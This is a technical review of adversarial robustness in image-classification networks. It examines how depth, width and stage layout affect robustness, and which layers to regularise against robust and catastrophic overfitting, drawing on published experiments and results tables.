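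LeCun initialisation, a standard way of choosing starting weights, gives the weights in a layer of m neurons a standard deviation of 1/√m. Each factor in the bound between layers of equal width is then 2√m/√m = 2, so the bound doubles with every layer.

The average effect of a perturbation can behave in the opposite way. In *Robustness in deep learning* (2022), Zhu, Liu and colleagues studied random perturbations, because a Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case. They measured

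E ‖∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖

where x̂ is a random point within distance ε of the input x, and E is the average over inputs, perturbations and starting weights. A higher value means a more sensitive network. For a network with D layers of width m, d input numbers and o outputs, this sensitivity divided by ε is at most, up to a constant factor,

( √(D³m/d) · e^(−m/D³) + √(o/d) ) · γ^(D−2)

The value of γ depends on how the weights are initialised. Under LeCun initialisation it is about 0.71, so the bound falls exponentially as layers are added to a wide network. A random LeCun layer preserves the length of a vector on average, and ReLU then removes about half of the squared length. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to compensate, which gives γ = 1. The bound then rises with depth, but only polynomially. A third scheme, common in theoretical work, gives a similar rise.

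With each layer, the worst-case bound can therefore double while the average sensitivity to random perturbations falls by about 29%, even with the same starting weights. The average is less relevant to adversarial robustness because an attacker looks for the worst case.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, derived a third relationship. They found that the gradient of the loss at the worst point within the attacker's budget grows at most in proportion to √(mD), where m is the number of neurons per layer and D is the number of layers. Doubling the depth would then increase the bound by about 41%. Zhu and colleagues point out that the proof requires m/(log m)⁶ to be at least D¹², which for ten layers means more than a trillion neurons per layer.

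In all three analyses, the weights are either random or stay close to their starting values during training (lazy training). Zhu and colleagues also studied networks whose weights move further, but only with two layers, so those results cannot show an effect of depth.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also measured how much PGD attacks changed the activations of trained networks. The change per unit of perturbation grew from block to block within each stage and dropped at the start of the next. Narrowing stage 1 reduced this ratio in that stage but not at the network's output. They explain that their bound considers each layer only together with its neighbours, whereas later layers can offset the effects of earlier ones.

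### The law of robustness

Another line of theory concerns the number of weights. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a network needs many more weights to fit noisy labels smoothly than to fit them at all. Their result, the law of robustness, is roughly

L ≥ √(nd/p)

for n training examples of d numbers each and a network with p weights, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It applies to a network that fits the training labels more closely than their noise should allow, which means it has memorised some of the noise. When similar inputs have different labels, the output has to change quickly between them, and only a large network can fit many such pairs without steep changes elsewhere.

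A Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore needs at least about nd weights, whereas the construction by Zhang and colleagues fits any labels with only 2n + d. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Two networks that researchers often train adversarially fall on either side of this number, with 36.5 million and 267 million weights. The number is only a rough threshold, because the law leaves out constants and real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The proof also assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs.

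The law sets a minimum number of weights for smoothness, but having enough weights does not make a network smooth. The minimum is the same whether the weights come from adding layers or widening existing ones, so the law gives no reason to prefer depth to width.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, which means resisting attacks on new data as well as on the training examples. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address this question for models that minimise squared error. If an attacker can move an input by a distance ρ, the output changes by at most Lρ. A model with training error R therefore has a training error under attack of at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, no model can have an expected error below the noise in the labels, σ². The gap between the two is at least

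σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

For example, suppose σ² = 0.25, Lρ = 0.1 and the model fits every training label exactly. Its training error under attack is then at most 0.01, but its error on new data is at least 0.25. A model can thus memorise noise smoothly, resist attacks on its training examples and still do badly on new ones.

More and colleagues then ask how large L must be when a model overfits in this way. Across all smooth functions, they find that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate earlier work found without considering attacks. For functions with low error under attack, the minimum L also depends on the attacker's budget. For data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10, the n^(1/d) rate hardly constrains a network, since 50,000^(1/3072) is about 1.004. Their argument involves the number of weights only under a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry, and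 it does not involve depth.

### Depth and width in adversarial training

The best evidence that depth helps comes from ImageNet. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) trained ResNets of increasing depth on adversarial images and attacked them with 2,000 steps of PGD. Increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The same increase raised the accuracy of networks trained without adversarial images by only 0.5 points on unaltered images. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, and the 638-layer network also classified 68.7% of unaltered images correctly, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer network.

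Xie and Yuille conclude that adversarial images are harder to fit than ordinary ones, so a network that is deep enough for ordinary training may be too shallow for adversarial training. However, their deeper networks also had more weights, and were not compared with wider networks that had the same number of weights. Some training details mattered much more than depth. For example, leaving ordinary images out of the training batches raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152 from 20.9% to 39.2%. These accuracies are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10, because the budget was twice as large, at 16/255, but the attacker had to make the network choose one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

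On CIFAR-10, most researchers use Wide ResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WRN-28-10, for instance, has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of filters in each. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared WRN-46-15 with the shallower but wider WRN-28-20, which took about as long to train. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher, or 0.66 points higher when both also trained on extra images.

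These differences are small but probably not just due to chance. When Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times, robust accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. However, they trained the larger networks only twice each and kept the better of the two.

Increasing depth and width together also helps only slightly. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained four Wide ResNets with the same method and tested them with AutoAttack:

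| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 85.2% | 52.6% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 85.5% | 52.8% |

The largest network has more than seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its robust accuracy is only 1.1 points higher.

Part of the reason may be that researchers often use the same training settings for every network size. Wu and colleagues investigated this for width. Robust accuracy requires an answer to be both correct and stable, so they measured clean accuracy separately from stability, the share of images whose predicted class does not change under attack, whether or not it is correct. They used a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

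(loss on the original image) + λ · (penalty for changing the prediction under attack)

The number λ sets how strongly training favours stable answers. These are their results for 34-layer networks against 20-step PGD:

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
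| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At the usual λ of 6, wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and the widest was no more robust than the one half as wide. In the last three rows, which use the best λ for each width, the widest network was the most robust and needed the strongest penalty.

Studies of depth could have the same problem. Huang, Lu and colleagues used TRADES with the weight λ fixed at 6 by default, so the largest networks in their comparison may have been further from their best settings than the smallest ones were. Retuning λ for networks of different depths and equal width would test this.

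### Which stages should have more layers

Two networks of equal depth can differ in robustness because their layers are divided differently among stages. Huang, Wang and colleagues studied this with WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They trained 125 versions on CIFAR-10, giving each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks.

Adding weights did not reliably make networks more robust. Some networks with over 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million weights differed by up to 6 points in robust accuracy. The most robust version had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and about half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th. When the researchers changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage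 raised it.

Reducing the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 had a similar effect, raising robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from about 52% to 55%. Removing the last stage, however, left the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one. Huang, Wang and colleagues think that early stages need many weights to learn from adversarial examples, whereas the last stage, being nearest the output, most directly affects how far a perturbation changes the output. Their explanation would fit the evidence that robustness depends heavily on early layers.

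Doubling the width of every stage in the narrowed design produced WRN-34-R, which has about the same number of weights as WRN-34-12. With standard adversarial training, WRN-34-R had an advantage over WRN-34-12 of 2.3 points against 20-step PGD, but only 0.9 points against AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Across several training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gain against AutoAttack ranged from about 0.4 to 1.7 points.

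Comparing networks by their number of weights also favours designs with large early stages, because early layers have fewer weights than late ones but need about as much computation. WRN-34-R therefore needs twice as many operations per image as WRN-34-12. In tests by Huang, Lu and colleagues, WRN-34-R's robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than WRN-34-12's, but only 0.6 points higher than that of WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation as WRN-34-R.

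Huang, Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in a larger experiment. They trained 343 networks with between 16 and 70 layers, giving each of the three stages between 2 and 11 blocks. Total depth had no substantial correlation with robust accuracy. They then ranked networks with the same total number of blocks, which needed similar amounts of computation. The best networks had about the same number of blocks in each of the first two stages and half as many in the last (2:2:1), while the worst had most of their blocks in the last stage. A similar experiment with 512 combinations of widths favoured a width ratio of 2:2.5:1.

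With these ratios fixed, they varied the balance between depth and width at a constant amount of computation, using the measure

r = (total blocks) / (total blocks + sum of the width factors)

Robust accuracy rose until r reached about 0.7 and fell quickly beyond that. The usual networks are much wider for their depth. WRN-28-10 has four blocks and a width factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so r = 12/(12 + 30), or 0.29, and for WRN-70-16 it is 0.41. The recommended network with about the same computation as WRN-28-10 has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and width factors of 5, 7 and 3. It was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many weights. The value of 0.7 applies only to this family of networks, because it depends on how one counts blocks and width.

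Greater depth can therefore improve robustness at a fixed amount of computation, even though total depth alone is a poor predictor of robustness. Many of the deeper networks among the 343 had their extra blocks in the last stage, where they reduced robustness. In the later experiment, the blocks were already well placed, and the networks were made narrower as they were made deeper.

The ImageNet result is harder to reconcile with the lack of correlation on CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille's networks appeared to underfit their training data, so they may simply have needed more weights. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, so extra weights may be less useful there.

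### The most robust networks

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Its top entries for CIFAR-10 have long been deep networks. In December 2022, according to Huang, Lu and colleagues, the first six all used versions of WRN-70-16 or WRN-106-16. Their own network ranked seventh, with a robust accuracy of 63.7%. It had only 19.2 million weights, while each of the six above it had at least 250 million more.

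Depth does not explain most of the progress since 2020, because the leading networks have often had the same number of layers. These networks all have 70 layers and a nominal width factor of 16:

| Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 57.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 photographs | 65.9% |
| Second on RobustBench in early 2024 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.7% |
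| First on RobustBench in early 2024 | 50 million synthetic images | 71.1% |

The leader in early 2024 had a redesigned architecture and a clean accuracy of 93.3%. New entries may have raised the record since then.

The networks in the table differed in their training methods too, so not all of the improvement is due to data. When Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of data separately, adding the 500,000 photographs raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 50.8% to 58.4%, about eight times the gain from their deeper design. In their final networks without extra data, WRN-70-16 was only 0.3 points more robust than WRN-34-20, although it had twice as many layers.

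### Networks without adversarial training

Perturbations grow much more in ordinarily trained networks than in adversarially trained ones, so extra layers might make ordinary networks easier to attack. Two studies of network intrusion detection, in which a model classifies internet traffic as harmless or malicious, found this pattern.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers on records of internet traffic, and again on MNIST digits. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by the full budget ε in a single step. For traffic, the important measure is the share of malicious records that the network still detects:

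| Hidden layers | Malicious traffic detected, no attack | Detected, ε = 0.08 | Detected, ε = 0.1 | Digits classified correctly, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 93% | 70% | 35% |
| 2 | 100% | 89% | 53% | 43% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 43% | 29% | 48% |
| 4 | 100% | 54% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 25% | 0% | 45% |

Without an adversarial attack, all five networks detected almost all malicious traffic. At the largest attack budget, the deepest network detected none. Its accuracy was still 80% because it labelled all traffic as harmless, and most of it was.

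On digits, the deeper networks were somewhat more robust than the one with a single hidden layer. elShehaby and Matrawy call the effect of depth on images modest. They suggest that images have so many input values that even a shallow network is easy to attack, whereas traffic records have only 78, which gives an attacker fewer options until extra layers make the model more complex. The digit networks are a weak comparison because they classified only 87% to 91% of unaltered digits correctly, which is low for MNIST and suggests they may not have been well trained.

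The traffic experiment also does not isolate the effect of depth. The shallowest network had a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, while the deepest included a layer of 512 and had about 30 times as many connection weights. Any of these differences could have made the deepest network easier to attack.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, covered about 2,200 configurations of the same five architectures. They varied the number of input features from 12 to 123, used three activation functions and added two multi-step attacks, including PGD. For every attack and activation function, the average attack success rate rose with the number of hidden layers. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made little difference.

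elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a network with one hidden layer, ReLU and about 30 features as a substitute for adversarial training. At a budget of 0.5, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with over 50% for deeper networks that had been through adversarial training. But the deeper networks used all 123 features, and the study itself found that extra features generally made attacks easier. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the advantage came from having fewer layers.

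### Whether weak attacks explain the results

A weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-101 whose accuracy was 50.2% against ten steps of PGD but 0.8% against 2,000 steps. Gowal and colleagues found that a WRN-70-16 scored 71.1% against 20 steps and 60.6% against a stronger set of attacks. If an attack's strength varies with the depth of the network it targets, the results can show a false effect of depth or hide a real one.

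The single-step attack used on the digits, FGSM, could have hidden an effect of depth. FGSM works best when the loss changes at a steady rate across the whole perturbation budget. If the loss curves more sharply in deeper networks, FGSM will miss more of their adversarial examples, and they will seem more robust than they are. Checking this would require a stronger attack.

For the traffic data, weak attacks could explain the observed trend only if they failed more often on shallow networks. The single-step attack alone cannot be the cause, because multi-step attacks gave the same result. But all of the attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could still distort the comparison. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the low success rate against ReLU networks to masking, since ReLU has a gradient of zero for negative inputs. They count this as an advantage, but an attacker might still find the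 adversarial examples without using gradients.

Masking by ReLU is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because attacks also succeeded more often against deeper networks with the other two activation functions. Neither study used AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. A better test would apply such attacks to networks of the same width but different depths, and compare these networks with shallower, wider ones with the same number of weights.

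## Which layers to regularise in adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks lose robustness if training continues too long. Regularisation can limit this decline, but it is difficult to choose which layers to regularise, because robustness seems to depend heavily on early layers, while the memorisation that regularisation is meant to prevent occurs mostly in late ones.

### Robust overfitting

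In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving even after the network fits nearly all its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule called for smaller weight updates. It then fell for the rest of the run, while the network became ever more robust on its training images. The same happened on other datasets:

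| Dataset | Attack budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, cutout (which masks part of each training image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). None did better than early stopping, which means using the network as it was at its best epoch. Neither lowering the learning rate more smoothly nor changing the size of the network prevented the decline in robustness. Only adding unlabelled images gave a more robust network than early stopping, and only at certain epochs.

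Plain adversarial training with early stopping also matched most of the field's apparent progress. It was as robust as TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test images, so their peak accuracies are slightly too high.

### Memorised labels as a possible cause

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can memorise random labels when the training images are adversarial examples. With TRADES, a WRN-28-10 reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images. With PGD-based training, the same network failed to learn the labels. The TRADES result showed that the network had enough weights to memorise them, so Dong and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in the gradients.

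Let J be the loss on the attacked image and L the loss on the original one. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, they proved that

‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

where ε is the attack budget and K limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. The last term arises because a small change in the weights can lead the attack to a quite different point within the budget. The gradient can then jump even though the weights have barely moved. TRADES avoids much of this instability by fitting the unaltered images first. When Dong and colleagues started PGD-based training on unaltered images and gradually shifted it to attacked ones, it memorised random labels too.

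Dong and colleagues then proposed that memorisation also causes robust overfitting when the labels are correct. For example, if a photograph shows a cat that looks rather like a dog, even a good classifier should be unsure about it after an attack, but the training label still assigns "cat" a probability of 1. They argue that such labels act like label noise, which the network eventually memorises.

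Two observations support this. Robust overfitting did not occur when the attack budget was too small to make many images ambiguous. Two networks trained from different starting weights also had high losses on largely the same images (a rank correlation of 0.85), so the difficulty seems to come from the data.

Their remedy, temporal ensembling, discourages excessive certainty. It keeps a running average p_i of the network's predictions for each training image x_i and adds a penalty to the loss:

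p_i ← 0.9 p_i + 0.1 f(x_i)

penalty = w ‖f(x_i′) − p̂_i‖²

x_i′ is the attacked image, p̂_i is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and w sets the strength of the penalty. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9% without the penalty, and only from 55.8% to 54.8% with it.

This result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the penalty affects the predictions for every image, including those with unambiguous labels. Researchers are still proposing other causes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) analyses robust overfitting in terms of the features of different classes. It also reports that the decline is less pronounced at a budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets, which is a weaker claim than that there is no decline.

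### The case for late layers

If robust overfitting is a form of memorisation, it might build up in late layers, where signs of memorised labels usually appear. The last two stages of a ResNet-18 also hold about 94% of its convolution weights. Regularising those stages would then reduce overfitting without constraining the early layers, which contributed most to robustness in experiments by Siddiqui and Breuel and by Bakiskan and colleagues.

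However, this argument relies on evidence of memorisation in late layers that comes mostly from ordinary training on wrong labels. Experiments that changed single layers often found memorisation spread through the network. Dong and colleagues' main experiments concern labels and images and do not compare layers, although later work cites them as evidence that late layers memorise.

### Resetting part of the late layers

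Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, built a method on this argument. They call it FOMO, for "Forget to Mitigate Overfitting". For a ResNet-18 it works as follows:

1. Train the network adversarially until epoch 105, shortly after the point at which robust overfitting usually begins.
2. Blend the current weights θ into a second copy of the network, with weights φ, using φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ.
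3. Pick 3.5% of the weights in the last two stages at random and replace them with new random values.
4. Train the whole network adversarially for five epochs, with an added penalty when its predictions differ from those of the second copy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until epoch 200, then use the second copy to classify new images.

The penalty in step 4, called a consistency loss, is

KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_φ(x)) + KL(f_θ(x + δ) ‖ f_φ(x + δ))

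where KL measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. It covers both the original image and the attacked one.

The published steps don't make clear how often the second copy is updated. If it changed only once every five epochs, the 19 updates by epoch 200 would replace less than 2% of its original weights, so the updates were probably more frequent.

On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 52.3% at its best epoch and 44.4% at the end of training. With FOMO, it reached 56.7% and 56.5%. FOMO also lowered robust accuracy on the training images from 92% to 69%, so the network fit them much less closely. Each epoch took about 3% longer with FOMO.

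Ramkumar and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | Best, PGD | End, PGD | Best, AutoAttack | End, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.3% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| + resetting late weights | 52.3% | 48.9% | 47.7% | 44.6% |
| + averaging the weights | 55.4% | 52.8% | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| + consistency loss | 56.7% | 56.5% | 51.4% | 51.3% |

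Resetting late weights accounts for 4.4 points of the 12-point gain in final accuracy against PGD, and 2.0 points of the 8.7-point gain against AutoAttack. It did not raise the best accuracy, probably because the best epoch came before the first reset. Resetting alone was therefore less effective than early stopping. The consistency loss closely resembles temporal ensembling, which greatly reduces robust overfitting without targeting particular layers.

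**Which stage to reset.** Even the 4.4 points do not show that late layers were the right choice, because resetting the same number of weights elsewhere might have worked as well. In an appendix, Ramkumar and colleagues come closer to testing this by resetting half the weights in one stage at a time. Resetting early stages often lowered robust accuracy on test images and did not stop the network from overfitting its training images. Resetting stage 3 or 4 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy.

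But resetting half of stage 4 erases about 4.2 million weights, compared with about 74,000 for half of stage 1. Erasing more weights should erase more of what the network has memorised, wherever those weights are. Ramkumar and colleagues suggest that early layers have less capacity to absorb new information, which is an explanation based on size as much as position. Resetting 70,000 weights in each stage would separate the effect of size from that of position.

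Resetting half of stage 1 also lowered test accuracy, although it affected far fewer weights. This is better evidence that early layers are a poor place for resets, because the number of weights reset cannot explain the drop.

Ramkumar and colleagues also tested adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which treats all layers alike. It shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training so that the network learns to tolerate such shifts. With AWP, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 54.7%. In the larger WRN-34-10, it fell by 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 for FOMO, though FOMO's accuracy remained higher. Preventing most robust overfitting therefore does not require favouring late layers.

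### Training only some of the stages

Freezing layers is another way to restrict where a network can overfit. In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They then reset one or more of its four stages and trained those adversarially, keeping the rest frozen.

Gowda and colleagues found that training stage 1, stage 2 or both reduced robust overfitting but lowered accuracy, while training stages 3 and 4 led to overfitting. Training stages 2 and 3 gave the best balance. It kept robust accuracy fairly stable and gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network. The overall pattern was the same when they fine-tuned the stages without resetting them first.

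These results are consistent with overfitting in late layers, but they also correlate with the number of trainable weights. Stages 1 and 2 together hold 6% of the convolution weights, stages 2 and 3 hold 23.5%, and stages 3 and 4 hold 94%. A network with few trainable weights may be unable to fit its adversarial training images closely enough to overfit.

The advantage over full training is also surprising, because Bakiskan and colleagues found that freezing a normally trained first stage lowered robust accuracy by about five points. If the fully trained network had already overfitted when Gowda and colleagues measured it, this would explain part of the difference.

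Gowda and colleagues did not fix the choice of stages in their final method, CURE. Instead, it chooses individual weights within every layer, using the score

score(w) = α ‖∂L(x)/∂w‖ + (1 − α) ‖∂L(x + δ)/∂w‖

The two terms measure how strongly the weight w affects the loss on ordinary and on attacked images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, α is 0.1, so attacked images count nine times as much as ordinary ones. At each update, the 30% of weights with the lowest scores stay fixed. Later in training, the score favoured certain middle and late layers. Like FOMO, CURE averages the network's weights over time and adds a consistency loss.

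With CURE, robust accuracy no longer fell late in training. A ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 50.2% accuracy against AutoAttack at the end, while one trained with plain adversarial training had 48.2% at its best epoch and 42.5% at the end. In a WRN-34-10, however, CURE reached 52.1%, while plain training with early stopping reached 53.4%. CURE's clearer advantage was in clean accuracy, which was 87.1% compared with 85.9%.

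Selecting weights alone added little robustness. In a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 48.4% to 49.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 81.3%. Adding the averaging and consistency loss raised accuracy against AutoAttack to 49.7% and clean accuracy to 86.8%.

### Measuring which layers to regularise

Researchers can also choose which layers to regularise by measuring how each one responds to an attack. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022) uses the perturbation-to-signal ratio of each layer l as its score, C_l. The method averages this score over a sample of images and selects any layer whose average score exceeds the mean across layers by a chosen number of standard deviations. Adversarial training then includes a penalty γ_l C_l for each selected layer, where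 γ_l sets the penalty's strength.

In both VGG-19 and a Wide ResNet, the penalty was applied to the second layer from the input. Different layers were compared only on a toy problem, in which a small perceptron separates two interlocking half-circles of points. With TRADES alone, accuracy averaged over six attack budgets was 79.6%. Adding the penalty to the third layer, which the measurement had selected, raised accuracy to 84.3%, while adding it to the first or second layer lowered accuracy to about 77%. Regularising the wrong layer can therefore be worse than regularising none, at least in a very small network.

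On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised robust accuracy by only about one point at a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255). These tests also used FGSM, the weak single-step attack, against which even a normally trained VGG-19 had a robust accuracy of 43.9%. The normally trained networks of Bakiskan and colleagues, by contrast, had 0% against PGD. A gain this small against a weak attack does not show that the network became more robust.

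The measurement can also mislead because a layer with a large C_l may be passing on damage that began in earlier layers. Comparing its C_l with the previous layer's would show how much damage the layer itself adds.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training replaces PGD with FGSM, usually from a random starting point, and takes much less time. But it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks falls from its peak to almost zero within a few training updates.

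In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using single-step attacks with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. At its best epoch, the network's robust accuracy was 34.3% against FGSM and 26.0% against ten-step PGD. By the end of training, its accuracy rose to 76.6% against FGSM but fell to 0% against PGD.

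Rice and colleagues treat catastrophic overfitting as a separate phenomenon from robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, the network fits its training images too closely and gradually becomes less robust on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, it adapts to one particular attack and loses its resistance to others. A good layer to regularise against one failure may not be a good layer to regularise against the other.

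A network can lower its training loss by making the loss surface so uneven that FGSM's single large step misses the harmful points. Most remedies are therefore designed to keep the loss close to linear around each image.

**Perturbing hidden activations.** One such remedy is single-step latent adversarial training, from Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*. It perturbs the activations of some hidden layers as well as the image. For the activation h_k of layer k, the perturbation is

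δ_k = η_k · sign(∇_{h_k} L)

where η_k is the step size. Computing the gradient for the image already produces the gradients for all the hidden layers, so the method needs almost no extra time. Each number in the activation moves by η_k in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss therefore rises by

η_k · ‖∇_{h_k} L‖₁

which is the step size times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. If an activation had three numbers with gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, a step of 8/255 would raise the loss by about 0.031 × 0.8 = 0.025. Training against this increase favours small gradients, which also tends to make the loss more nearly linear.

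Park and Lee divided a WRN-28-10 into four groups of layers and tested perturbations at the end of different groups on CIFAR-10. They always perturbed the image as well:

| Hidden layers perturbed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 85.9% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Groups 3 and 4 | 84.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four groups | 81.4% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

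Perturbing the early groups prevented the collapse, while perturbing only the late ones did not. Adding the late groups to the early ones made little difference to robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Multi-step training was still more robust, at 48.7% against AutoAttack, but took nearly four times as long.

A perturbation in an early layer passes through every later layer, so they all have to learn to resist it, whereas one in a late layer affects only the few layers that remain. The result shows that the perturbation should enter the network early, but the weights that need to change could still be in later layers. Park and Lee also used the same step size everywhere. That step is relatively weaker where activations are typically larger, so the groups may not have received comparably strong perturbations.

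In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Before, during and after the collapse, they added random changes to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss varied. At the peak of robustness, early layers were less sensitive to these changes than late ones. During the collapse, sensitivity rose first in the early layers, and afterwards they were the most sensitive.

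Lin and colleagues also calculated the singular values of each layer's filters, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. The largest values grew most in early layers, where they nearly tripled. They concluded that large weights in early layers had formed "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which resist single-step attacks without providing real robustness.

This was tested by removing weights from a network that had already collapsed. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in layers 1 to 5 lowered accuracy against FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy against PGD to 2.65%. Removing small weights from the same layers had almost no effect, and removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 was less effective.

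The drop against FGSM supports the idea that early layers contain a shortcut, because the network evidently relied on those weights to resist that attack. The recovery against PGD is much weaker evidence, because damage alone could raise accuracy from zero to 2.65%, which is still well below chance.

**Regularising early layers more strongly.** Lin and colleagues used this analysis to design a version of weight perturbation for single-step training. During training, they shift the weights of layer l in a harmful direction by a distance proportional to the size of those weights and to

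λ_l = β · [1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ]

where L is the number of layers, β sets the overall strength and γ = 0.3. In a 17-layer network, the first layer receives the full strength β, the second 35% of it, the fifth 16% and the last less than 1%. The method uses the same gradient computation for the image and the weights, so it adds only about 7% to the training time.

At a budget of 16/255, single-step training from random starting points ended with 0% accuracy against AutoAttack. Adding the layer-dependent perturbation raised this to 15.7%, compared with 22.0% for ten-step training. At 8/255, where single-step training did not collapse even without the perturbation, adding it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

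Lin and colleagues also varied how they spread the perturbation over the layers, which tests the choice of layers more directly than most of the other studies. Perturbing only the first layer did not prevent the collapse. Perturbing all layers equally prevented it, but clean accuracy fell to 30.0%, compared with 64.8% for the decreasing schedule, and accuracy against AutoAttack was 12.5%. Late layers therefore seem to need much less of this regularisation than early ones. None of these schedules perturbed late layers more than early ones, so the comparison does not show whether strong perturbation of late layers could also have prevented the collapse.

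Zhao and colleagues argue instead that a collapsed network learns something like a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. In their account, the collapsed network recognises the perturbation's pattern through a separate pathway and uses it to classify the attacked image.

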